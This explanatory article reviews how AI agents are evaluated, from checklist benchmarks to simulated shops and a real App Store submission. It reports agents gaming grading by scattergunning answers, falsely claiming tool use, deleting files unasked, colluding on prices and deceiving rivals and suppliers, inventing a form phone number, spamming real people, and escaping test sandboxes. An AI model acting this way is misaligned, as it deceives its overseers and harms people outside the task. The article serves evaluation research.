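# Evaluating AI agents in open-ended, escalating and time-pressured tasks

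## How open-ended tests differ from checklist benchmarks

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by acting repeatedly through software tools, using the result of each action to choose the next. It may read files, send emails, run code or place orders. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers test what agents can do, mostly with checklist benchmarks, which are suites of fixed tasks whose success criteria the designers set in advance and check item by item, usually with a program. Since early 2025, a growing number of researchers have also given agents open-ended tasks, which allow many acceptable courses of action and have no complete list of right answers. Some of these tasks become harder as they go on, and in some, time passes while the agent computes. The choice of test matters because decisions about funding, regulation and safety increasingly rest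 on the scores, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*.

### One shop, two tests

In a short test, an agent might have to restock an invented shop once. One file lists the current stock of 12 boxes of tea, 25 loaves of bread and 20 bars of soap, and another lists the owner's targets of 40, 60 and 20. The correct order is 28 boxes of tea, 35 loaves and no soap, and a ten-line script can check the agent's order against it.

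The agent's environment is everything it can observe and change during the test, which here means the two files, an order form and a mailbox. The model only produces text. A separate program called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold, turns that text into actions such as opening a file or submitting the form, and passes the results back. The score depends on both the model and the harness. Mercor (2026), a company that makes tests and training data for AI models, warns that running one of its benchmarks with a different revision of the agent software changes behaviour and may mean the results can't be compared with the published ones.

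A run, or episode, is one execution of the task from its starting state to its end. Before the next run, the tester resets the environment to a chosen starting state: 12, 25 and 20 items on the shelves, a blank form, an empty mailbox.

In an open-ended test, the agent gets the same shop with some money in the bank and runs the business for a simulated year. It chooses suppliers, decides what to stock, sets prices and answers complaints. Customers arrive at random, but the simulator generates its random choices from a starting number, called the seed. Two runs with the same seed can therefore begin with the same weather and the same customers, at least until the agents' decisions start to change who comes in. The tester can still compute a score, such as the bank balance on 31 December, but there is no answer key. Thousands of different sequences of orders end in a profit, nobody knows the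 best one, and a purchase that looks foolish in March may prove profitable in April. Vending-Bench, which simulates a vending-machine business, is one such test.

The year in the shop is longer than the single order and sounds harder and more hectic, but open-endedness, difficulty and time pressure are separate properties. A task can lack an answer key without getting harder or putting the agent under time pressure. If the tester asks for a one-page plan for the summer season, many plans would do, the tenth request is no harder than the first, and the agent can think for an hour without penalty. A task can also get harder and still have an answer key. The tester can ask for an order covering three products, then thirty, then three hundred with minimum quantities, and a script can still compute the correct order each time. Time can also matter when a task has a definite answer. If customers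 keep buying tea while the model computes, an order for 28 boxes that was correct at 4:30 may be two boxes short by 4:50.

A year-long simulation need not involve rising difficulty or time pressure. If demand stays flat, December is no harder than January. If the simulator waits for every decision, the agent can spend an hour computing what to do on one simulated morning and lose no sales. "The agent ran a shop for a year" is therefore an incomplete description of a test, because two tests that fit it may measure rather different things.

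### A checklist benchmark in detail

Checklist benchmarks can be complex. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, January 2026) contains 480 tasks that bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote for Mercor. Before writing any tasks, the professionals built 33 "worlds". Teams took roles such as partner and analyst, with one member playing the customer, and spent five to ten days working through a project, sending emails and producing spreadsheets and slide decks. Each world holds 166 files on average, which the agent reaches through mail, chat, document, spreadsheet and other applications.

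The professionals then wrote tasks that an agent can complete from those files. One task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, taking the share price from a valuation model and the earnings per share from the annual accounts. The answer is a single number, but finding the right inputs takes several steps. Experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks did a sample of 96 from scratch, taking an average of 1.37 hours per task. They also found minor faults in the prompt, criteria or supporting data of one task in ten, and the team then fixed such faults across the whole set.

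The experts wrote between one and ten criteria for each task, 4.06 on average. Each criterion is a short, self-contained statement that is either true or false of the agent's output, and the experts included only what the task would be incomplete without. In the invented shop, "the order contains 28 boxes of tea" would qualify, but "the order is sensible" would not. The experts also wrote a model answer for each task and checked it against their criteria.

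A second language model, the judge, grades each run one criterion at a time. For each criterion, it receives the task, the agent's output and a record of what the agent changed, and returns "met" or "not met". It is not given the steps the agent took. A run passes only if it meets every criterion. The main score, Pass@1, is the chance that one run on a randomly chosen task passes, which Vidgen and colleagues estimated from eight runs of each task. The best model in January, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.0%. It met 39.5% of the criteria on average, so much partly useful work counted as failure.

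The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of the 747 verdicts they had both given. But it wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that outputs had met, and under the all-or-nothing rule, one such error fails the whole output. If these errors were independent, the judge would fail about 7% of fully correct answers to a task with four criteria. It made no mistakes on the experts' own reference answers, which suggests that tidy answers are easier to grade than those agents produce.

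The environment's files are realistic, but its rules are less so. Vidgen and colleagues switched off web search to keep results reproducible, put each request into a single prompt, stopped any run after 250 steps and told the agent that it could not ask for help or clarification. A junior analyst would normally ask colleagues questions. But each of these rules makes it easier to give two agents the same test and to grade both by the same list.

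### What a benchmark score leaves out

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, describes three consequences of low construct validity: poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research and policy without robust evidence behind it. The restocking script is a good test of whether an agent can apply a stock rule but a very poor test of whether it can run a shop. Removing the answer key does not necessarily fix this. An agent may finish the simulated year with a large bank balance because the simulated supplier accepts absurdly low offers, in which case the balance measures skill at exploiting a weak simulator.

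Kapoor and colleagues argue that low construct validity can make a benchmark score too high or too low. They expect scores that are too high mainly because any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough to optimise for. Much current training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and the training strengthens whatever scored well. A benchmark provides both the tasks and the automatic scorer needed for this, and some evaluation platforms are also training platforms. A model can then become very good at tasks like those in the benchmark without becoming equally good at the work they are meant to represent.

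APEX-Agents' own scoring rules rewarded the wrong behaviour. In July 2026 its maintainers found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this scattergunning in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The criteria checked only whether the right information was present, so an answer that gave one valuation using the mean and another using the median could pass, while an answer that committed to the wrong one would fail. The score therefore no longer quite measured what a client would pay for. Bennett and colleagues do not establish that training caused the habit, and they concede that hedging is arguably right when a request is ambiguous.

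The revised benchmark cuts the set to 80 tasks per profession, adds missing information to the files, replaces the judge and includes a warning that scattershot answers earn no credit. Despite the warning, some older models' Pass@1 scores were more than 20% lower than under an ordinary judge.

The repair made it harder to compare results over time. On the original leaderboard, Mercor had reported 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, about double the January record. When the revised version opened in September, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%, and by late October Mercor listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. The agents have surely improved a great deal, but the tasks, the judge and the instructions changed between the 49.6% and the 68.6%, so the three scores don't form a single trend. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a structural problem, because many faults come to light only when a more capable model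 finds a shortcut, and correcting them means either rerunning the older models or giving up the comparison with them.

Test material also leaks. Tasks from well-known benchmarks, or close paraphrases of them, end up in training data, and agents with internet access have looked up answers during the test. It is hard to tell how much this raises scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public set of 89 command-line tasks, Mercor lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 83.5%, against 47.5% on Mercor's own extension of the benchmark. The drop may reflect unfamiliar tasks, but the extension may also simply be harder, which would explain why models from rival companies fall by similar amounts (GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.6 each lose almost 40 points). Mercor's figures also call for caution because it sells training data and tests.

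Benchmark designers also remove features of real work that get in the way of grading, such as vague requests and interventions by other people. Even when a task comes from real work, passing a program's check may not mean the result is usable. SWE-bench, for example, asks agents to fix reported faults in open-source software and accepts any fix that passes the tests, but the projects' maintainers would reject many of these fixes.

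Scores can also be too low for mundane reasons. An agent may fail a task it could have finished because it meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), reaches a limit on requests or gets stuck on a badly made button. With hundreds of tasks, nobody can step in each time. Cost is another reason. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on a single run in which an agent published an iPhone app, and an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having agents write a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can execute. APEX-Agents needed 3,840 runs for each model, which would cost $3.84 million per model at $1,000 a run. Benchmark designers therefore choose shorter tasks and tighter limits, which don't show what an agent could do with more resources.

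These errors do not cancel predictably. A model may gain points because it trained on tasks very like the benchmark's and lose points because a web page is broken, and the published percentage includes both effects.

### From single questions to the open world

Kapoor and colleagues sort existing evaluation methods into five levels. Tests at each higher level are closer to real use and take more work to run.

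| Level | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions and answers | MMLU and GPQA, multiple-choice exams on academic subjects | Users seldom put multiple-choice questions to a model |
| Open-ended chat | WildBench, Arena-Hard | One exchange, or a few short ones |
| Agent benchmarks that grade only the outcome | SWE-bench; WebArena, a set of tasks on websites | No information on how the agent succeeded or failed |
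| Agent benchmarks with log analysis | The time-horizon tests of METR, a research organisation | Predefined tasks in a closed environment |
| Open-world evaluations | The compiler; a small office shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run with real customers | Hard to reproduce, no common standard |

A log is the full record of what an agent did during a run. APEX-Agents grades only outcomes, but Vidgen and colleagues also did some analysis of the logs and found 36 runs out of 30,720 in which an agent had deleted files although no task called for it. Pass rates alone would not have revealed these deletions.

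"Open-world evaluation" is Kapoor and colleagues' term for a long, messy, real-world task that people judge by closely studying a few runs. They use five dimensions to decide whether a test qualifies. The first is openness, or whether the agent works with live users and services or in a closed environment known as a sandbox. The second is complexity and duration, since the work should take a person days or weeks. The third is the number of tasks, which should be small enough for someone to inspect each run closely. The fourth is human intervention, which means that people may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test. The fifth is the method of evaluation, which relies mainly on reading logs and less on averages. APEX-Agents falls on the benchmark side of all five.

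No single dimension determines whether a test counts as open-world. The compiler project and Anthropic's experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game both took place in sandboxes, but Kapoor and colleagues count them as open-world evaluations because of the overall pattern across dimensions. This is a reasonable way to classify tests in a young field, but it leaves a lot to judgement, so two readers could easily classify the same test differently.

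"Open-world" and "open-ended" are different ideas. In the essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues describe open-world tasks as ones whose success is hard to specify neatly, but their five dimensions don't include the lack of an answer key, rising difficulty or time pressure. The simulated year in the shop is open-ended because it has no answer key. It is only partly open-world, because it is a sandbox with invented customers, it may run without human help, and a tester can score it by the bank balance without opening a log. Publishing an app is the reverse case, since it involves real services and real reviewers, but whether the app appeared in the store is a yes-or-no question.

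### The case for checklists

Kapoor and colleagues present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, and they acknowledge that the newer method gives up some of benchmarking's advantages. They cite the statistician David Donoho, who called benchmarking the "secret sauce" of machine learning's success. A shared task with a shared score lets a group anywhere test a new method and show others that it works. Other groups cannot repeat a single long run in a changing environment under the same conditions. For example, the App Store's reviewers may decide differently next month, and the internet will contain more hints about the task a year from now.

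Comparing models depends on giving them the same tasks and conditions. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, requires identical conditions for every model, including the same prompting strategies and evaluation criteria. Vidgen and colleagues gave eight models the same 480 tasks, so they could show that the one-point gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance and that both were reliably ahead of the other six. If each model had published one app instead, the results could not have supported a ranking, because two runs of the same agent can differ more than two different agents do.

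Checklist benchmarks are also easier to reuse. Building APEX-Agents took 256 experts, but a judge model then gave about 125,000 verdicts without taking up their time, and it can grade new models the same way. Open-world evaluations need experts every time, and their logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so even a careful reader may miss something.

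One well-documented success is enough to show that an agent can do a task, but a benchmark with a small budget per task may never produce one. Open-ended tests are therefore better suited to finding out whether an agent can do something at all. Measuring which of two agents succeeds more often, or whether this year's agents are better than last year's, requires many comparable runs, which checklist benchmarks provide.

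### The same tasks under different graders

How open-ended a test is depends on its grading as well as its tasks. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has 1,320 tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, 220 of which are public. In one, a touring band's sound technician must draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker. A venue would care both about details with a definite answer, such as which musician needs which loudspeaker, and about the layout, which has no single right answer.

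In the original study, professionals from the relevant occupation read the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by a human expert. They judged the human's work alongside the models' rather than using it as an answer key. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model produced three versions per task and three people graded each version, so the 220 public tasks required 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time at that pace. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of comparisons.

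GDPval resembles an open-world evaluation in that experts judge long, varied work. But its tasks arrive fully specified in one prompt, the agent has nobody to talk to, and the graders looked at finished work without studying logs. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts almost as often, 66% of the time, but they do not consider it a full substitute. An agreement rate cannot show whether the grader's errors are scattered or consistently favour one style of work.

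Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same 220 public tasks but replaces the human graders with a panel of judge models. Each model attempts every task once in a common harness with web access. The judges compare the results in pairs, and the wins and losses determine each model's Elo rating, as in chess. Kapoor and colleagues observe that this version works much like a benchmark that grades only outcomes.

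Changing the graders also changes what the score means. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the table with 1866 points, plus or minus 26, on a scale that fixes one DeepSeek model at 1600. Two competitors were within ten points of it, too close to tell apart. The rating is quick to update and covers far more models than human experts could, but it only ranks them against one another, whereas the 47.6% from 2025 came from a comparison with a professional's work.

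## Simulated and live worlds without a script

Designers of open-ended tests write rules instead of a script of events. When an agent runs the invented shop for a year, a simulator uses these rules to compute what happens next from the current state of the shop and the agent's latest action. The tea might run out on 14 May, for example, because of a cold spring, a small order in April and a slow supplier. A script written beforehand would fail as soon as the agent did something its writer didn't expect. A complaint about stale bread scheduled for 10 April would make no sense if the agent had stopped selling bread in February.

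Even simple rules can produce events that their designers did not foresee. Part of the state may be hidden, so that the agent sees customers leave but not why. The effects of a decision may take weeks to appear, and by then the agent has made many others. If other agents run competing shops, each shop's sales depend on the others' prices. Testers can also skip the simulator and have the agent deal with a real supplier or licensing office, which follows its own rules and may change them without notice.

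### A vending machine and a late delivery

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models manage a single simulated vending machine with twelve slots. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate the machine. It could send and read emails, search the web, and look up its stock and bank balance. It instructed a sub-agent, a second language model that stood in for a human helper, to do physical work such as filling the machine, collecting cash and setting prices.

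Each action advanced the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, and the agent could also skip to the next morning. It saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could store notes and look them up later. A run lasted at most 2,000 messages and ended early if the agent failed to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. The score was the agent's final net worth, which was the money in the bank and in the machine plus the wholesale value of unsold stock.

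The simulator combined formulas with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the agent emailed a real wholesaler, the simulator looked up that wholesaler's products on the web and had GPT-4o write the reply. Goods arrived a few days after an order. To simulate customers, GPT-4o produced three numbers for each product: a reference price, a normal level of sales and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by about 20%. The simulator then adjusted the result for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and added random noise. The agent saw none of these numbers and learned each morning only what the machine had sold.

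Nine models played five times each. One person played once, for five hours, with the same instructions, and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini $907, while the other seven models averaged less than $844. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and noted that weekends were busier, which the person had missed. In its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476.

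Bad runs usually started when the agent treated an order as delivered before it had arrived. After ordering, the agent received an email giving the expected delivery day, and on that day it told the sub-agent to fill the machine. But deliveries could arrive later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have waited a few hours or checked the stock again. Many agents instead looked for the cause of a problem that did not exist, and most never returned to selling.

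The models then behaved very differently. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed and then, because the simulator kept charging $2 a day, emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from thirty days to one second. For about 1,300 messages, o3-mini wrote that it was using its tools but did not call them. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run, after hundreds of useless messages, when it noticed the date on an old email. The delivery crisis arose from two ordinary rules, one about what the confirmation email contains and another about the time of day when goods arrive, rather than from anything Backlund and Petersson had scripted.

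The agents' limited memory does not seem to explain why their sales stopped. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day its sales stopped, and found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.167). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Nine models are too few to settle the question, but in a separate experiment GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. If a simple shortage of memory were the cause, the larger memory should have helped.

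With the same small model, raising the daily fee from $2 to $5 ended every run within 100 simulated days, as one would expect. Removing the fee did not increase sales, which would also have been hard to guess from the rules. With nothing to pay, the agent tended to get stuck skipping from one day to the next.

Andon Labs has since retired this version. Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. According to *Vending-Bench 2* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it also adds adversarial suppliers and other disruptions. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937, each averaged over five runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 for the Opus 5 figure, much more than the $245 between the two Claude models,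 so their order is uncertain. Epoch AI takes its scores from this leaderboard, so its listing is not an independent check.

### Customers whose satisfaction the agent cannot see

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) computes almost everything in its simulator from explicit formulas, to avoid simulated suppliers that agents can talk into unrealistic terms. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software by subscription. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy.

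The agent has 34 tools, which it uses by writing and running Python code. They cover prices, advertising, research, server capacity, customer support, negotiations with large clients and posts on a simulated social network. The agent can also query a database of 19 tables containing orders, payments, support tickets and other records. The simulator pauses while the agent works through each simulated week, however many steps that takes. At the start of the next week, the harness clears the agent's history except for its instructions and a memory file that the agent maintains.

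The simulated customers belong to 26 groups. Each customer has a maximum price and, for every price below it, a minimum acceptable quality. A customer subscribes when the product's quality exceeds that minimum and may cancel when no plan offers enough quality for its price anymore. The agent can't look up these thresholds or the customers' satisfaction, so it has to infer them from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on the social network.

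The formula for new customers illustrates why this is difficult. Every day, for each group, the simulator computes roughly the following:

expected new prospects = reputation × market saturation × season × social-media reaction × demand surge × (advertising + word of mouth)

It then draws the actual number from a Poisson distribution, a standard way of modelling random counts, so an expected 20 prospects may turn out to be 14 or 27. Suppose sign-ups fall by 40% while the agent's advertising spending stays the same. The reputation factor may have dropped from 1.0 to 0.6. Or it may have dropped only to 0.8 while the saturation factor dropped from 1.0 to 0.75, which gives the same result because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The agent can't tell from the sign-up figures alone which happened. In the first case the company should probably spend more on quality and support. In the second it also needs to find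 new groups of customers, which means paying for market research.

Delays make the inference harder still. Research projects take a random amount of time and produce a random gain, and customers pay on monthly cycles. A fall in quality doesn't reduce revenue immediately but leads to cancellations later. Reputation also spreads between related groups, so poor service to one kind of corporate client may eventually drive away private customers the company has never neglected. When the agent improves the product, a simulated competitor raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement, more slowly if the agent aimed the improvement at one group.

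Randomness in such a world could easily make two runs incomparable. To limit this, Chen and colleagues give each part of the simulator its own random number generator. Under the same seed, market research always uncovers the same customer groups in the same order, whatever the agent has done elsewhere in the company.

Sixteen models ran three times each, always with seed 42. Only three finished any run with more than the $1 million they started with. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 reached $12.6 million, GPT-5.6 Sol $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 $2.4 million. All three also went bankrupt at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so twice, both times around day 190. Because the seed was the same, the differences between a model's runs must have started with the agent's own decisions. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but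 the best of their runs ended with $365,346.

A fixed rule earned more than any of the sixteen models. The rule is a program Chen and colleagues wrote that uses no language model. It sets prices and product plans once, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts server capacity to recent use. It finished with $15.8 million. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Chen and colleagues tried many settings of the rule and report the best, whereas an agent had one pass through the 500 days in each run. Still, they built the environment so that success would require constant revision of strategy. The agents may be poor at revising their strategies, or the simulator may reward revision less than Chen and colleagues intended. They estimate very loosely that a perfect manager could make $2.2 billion.

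The score is cash on day 500, so an agent is not penalized for ending with no customers, though few owners would consider such a business well run. Among the leading agents, Claude Opus 4.8 quickly built a large customer base, then let it fall to zero in the middle of the run and relied on its cash. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster and had no customers left by day 420. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base into the last week.

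Some evidence suggests that the better agents inferred more of what the simulator hides. Each customer group responds best to one advertising channel, which the agent can identify only from its sales records. Choosing channels at random would put 20% of spending on the best one. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 put more than that on it, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put less. In the opening weeks, the two Claude models also forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than the other three. But Chen and colleagues compared only five models, two from the top of the table and three from the bottom, and stronger models are likely to be better at many things.

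No model that Chen and colleagues tried in a 50-day version finished above its starting balance, so the simulation's length is not the only source of difficulty. A new company spends before it earns, so a shorter run requires less planning but also leaves less time to recover the initial costs. The harness also affected the results. In popular AI coding programs (Claude Code for Claude Fable 5 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol), the models took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less than in the researchers' own simple harness.

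### Rivals that are also agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. The business site Inc. Russia describes a July 2026 round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) competed on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The agents knew their rivals were AI models but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could complain to a simulated management, which accepted every complaint but never acted on any.

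GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that the sellers bought for $1.50. Once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price the next day, GPT-5.6 Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. This conflict arose without a script, from a shared street, an email tool and customers who would switch sellers to save a cent.

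Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements in all six runs. It also offered its rivals discounted wholesale goods if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts are hard to interpret because the reported figures don't include how many agreements each agent made. Price-fixing is also illegal in the United States, and an agent that breaks such a deal may deceive its rivals but benefit its customers. It would be more informative to know how often each agent proposed a deal it already planned to break, which Opus 5 did at least some of the time.

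Vending Times (2026), a trade publication, also misreported the earnings. It said that Opus 5 finished the competition with the highest average balance, $11,182, but that figure comes from the solo test. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site relaying another outlet's article, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol won the competition with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The error suggests that the agent that broke the most agreements also earned the most, but on TechFeed's figures it came second.

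A solo score is a poor guide to how an agent does against rivals. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives both results for three newer models:

| Model | Alone (mean of six runs) | Against the other two (four games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three models earned less in the arena than they did alone. Grok 4.7 finished $1,302 ahead of Opus 5.5 when each ran alone, but $164 behind it in the arena. Four games are too few to conclude much from the $164 gap, though the loss of Grok's lead is more noticeable.

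An agent's behaviour also changes with the models it competes against. Andon Labs found no collusion among these three models, although all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning duplicate shipments. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to start price collusion. In other business simulations, which Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Whether a model colludes therefore depends partly on its rivals, because it can't form a cartel if they refuse, and a model that would never propose a cartel may still join one.

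A designer can keep scores from depending on a single set of opponents by changing the rivals systematically. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight companies compete in one market for 500 days. In the first line-up, a different language model runs each company. In each of eight further line-ups, a fixed set of rules called Rule CEO replaces a different model. Each line-up runs with three seeds, which makes 27 markets, and every competitor, including Rule CEO, takes part in 24 of them.

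Rule CEO came fourth of the nine. It lost money on average, with a mean score of −$47,300, but never went bankrupt. The researchers had chosen its rules in a separate search over 75 simulated worlds, again an advantage the models didn't have, but three models still beat it. That is more encouraging for agents than the CEO-Bench result, where none did. However, the two tests differ in their markets, rules and scoring, so the better result isn't evidence of progress between June and September.

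Researchers at Andon Labs acknowledged that the agents in the July round knew they were in a simulation, and that Vending-Bench provides individual observations more than a firm basis for comparing models' trustworthiness. Petersson still argued against dismissing the results. He said people usually know the difference between a game and real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models do.

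### An app and its reviewers

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could get an application into Apple's real App Store. They asked for a simple one because other tests already cover programming. Publishing an app also involves signing certificates, a privacy policy at a public address, screenshots, compliance forms and review by Apple. These steps are slow and bureaucratic even when the code is easy. The experiment is the first in a series called CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations.

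The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a freely configurable harness that can operate a browser and work for days. Kapoor and colleagues gave it accounts at Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and a virtual Mac on which it could run any command, see the screen and click. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. They then did two dry runs to test the set-up, stopping each before submission to avoid filling Apple's queue with test apps. They found several faults and fixed them before the main run.

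Kapoor and colleagues also told the agent that it was being tested. Models increasingly recognise tests anyway, and a future model may read about published experiments like this one. The researchers argue that such awareness mainly threatens tests of whether a model behaves well. It matters less for tests of ability, because a model that gets an app published has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being tested. Telling the agent also let the researchers explain the rules. It could freely ask for help with things like CAPTCHAs, but they would count any human help it could have avoided.

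In the main run, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. Only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total went on building and submitting the app, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. A sub-agent woke the main agent every five minutes, instead of OpenClaw's default of every thirty. Partway through, the agent handed the checks to sub-agents and shortened its daily memory files without being asked, and the cost of waiting fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days would have cost $8,400. The total therefore depended much more on how long Apple took to reply and on a harness setting than on the difficulty of the task, and Kapoor and colleagues think that changes to the harness could cut it to a tenth.

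People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues had decided beforehand to separate unavoidable help from help that reflected a weakness of the agent, and they put only one case in the second group. In that case, the agent could not find the Apple account login details that the team had given it earlier. It asked for help, searched its memory at a team member's suggestion, and found a stored access key that let it continue without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues count this as a failure to keep track of information over a long run, since the agent could get past the login once it looked in the right place.

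The other four interventions were of three kinds. OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. Apple's software blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, so a person had to click. A person also had to approve the public release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgement call. That choice is defensible if the question is what the model can do. But a test of whether the whole system can publish apps unattended would have to count the crash, because OpenClaw users would presumably have crashes too.

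Kapoor and colleagues found a sixth problem only when they read the log afterwards, so it led to no intervention. The agent had filled in the phone number on Apple's form with an invented one from a range reserved for fiction. It had asked for help with the login details but did not ask for help here. The researchers suspect that their own rules played a part. To make the measurement fair, they had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have made inventing a number more attractive than asking for one.

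Apple's approval is also a weaker test than it sounds. The reviewers approved an app with a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors. They raised no substantive objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would handle a rejection, and a real submission might well go wrong at that point. The experiment does show that an agent could get through the process with little human help. Spammers could use the same method and would need to do the eight hours of preparation only once, so Kapoor and colleagues informed Apple four weeks before publishing.

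### Control, realism and cost

These tests give the tester very different amounts of control over what the agent encounters.

| Test | Who or what responds to the agent | What a tester can repeat | Reported use for one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, original version | A demand formula, and a language model writing as suppliers | The starting money and the rules | About 25 million tokens and 5 to 10 hours |
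| CEO-Bench | Formulas for customers and a competitor | Also the random draws, through the seed | $153 to $348 for the best runs of the top three models |
| CEO Arena | A simulated market with seven rival companies | Also the line-up, though not the rivals' decisions | At least 150 million tokens for all eight companies together |
| App Store experiment | Apple's staff and software | The agent's starting set-up | About $1,000 and ten days |

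A simulator allows a tester to change one thing and hold the rest constant. Backlund and Petersson, for example, could remove the daily fee and see how sales changed. Kapoor and colleagues had no way to get Apple to review the same app again with a stricter reviewer. A simulator can also run through 500 days of business in much less time, while an agent that deals with a real institution has to wait the usual time for a response.

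A simulator's design limits what it can reveal. The original Vending-Bench modeled customers with a formula, so they could buy more or less but could not argue. When Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small real shop, customers talked it into giving away stock. No number of runs with the formula would have uncovered that weakness. Designers can add talkative customers to later versions, and version 2 includes complaints and refund requests, but they usually learn from a live trial which features are missing. It therefore makes sense to look for problems in a few live runs, then use a simulation to measure how often they occur and under what conditions.

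Knowing that a test took place "in the real world" doesn't tell a reader how hard it was. Apple's reviewers were real but fairly lenient, while the simulated customers of NovaMind drove most of the companies that served them into bankruptcy.

Mistakes also do more harm outside a simulator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's email to the FBI was simulated and reached no one. In AI Village, a long-running project in which several agents pursue goals on the open internet, agents attempted to send hundreds of unsolicited emails to real people. Kapoor and colleagues kept their agent on a virtual machine, checked it every day and relied on the human approval before release as a last safeguard. The invented phone number got past all three measures. They now recommend having a second agent review the first one's actions as they happen and raise an alarm, as well as reading the logs afterwards.

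Closed tests need similar precautions. Several times in 2026, agents under test escaped environments that their developers believed were isolated and reached real systems, including some that belonged to other organisations. Testers therefore need to check from inside the environment which networks and accounts an agent can reach, give it only the working passwords it needs, and have someone watch the run who can stop it.

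## Clocks that keep running while the agent thinks

CEO-Bench and the original Vending-Bench use a paused clock, so thinking takes no simulated time. Under a live clock, the environment keeps changing while the agent computes, and a good decision can come too late.

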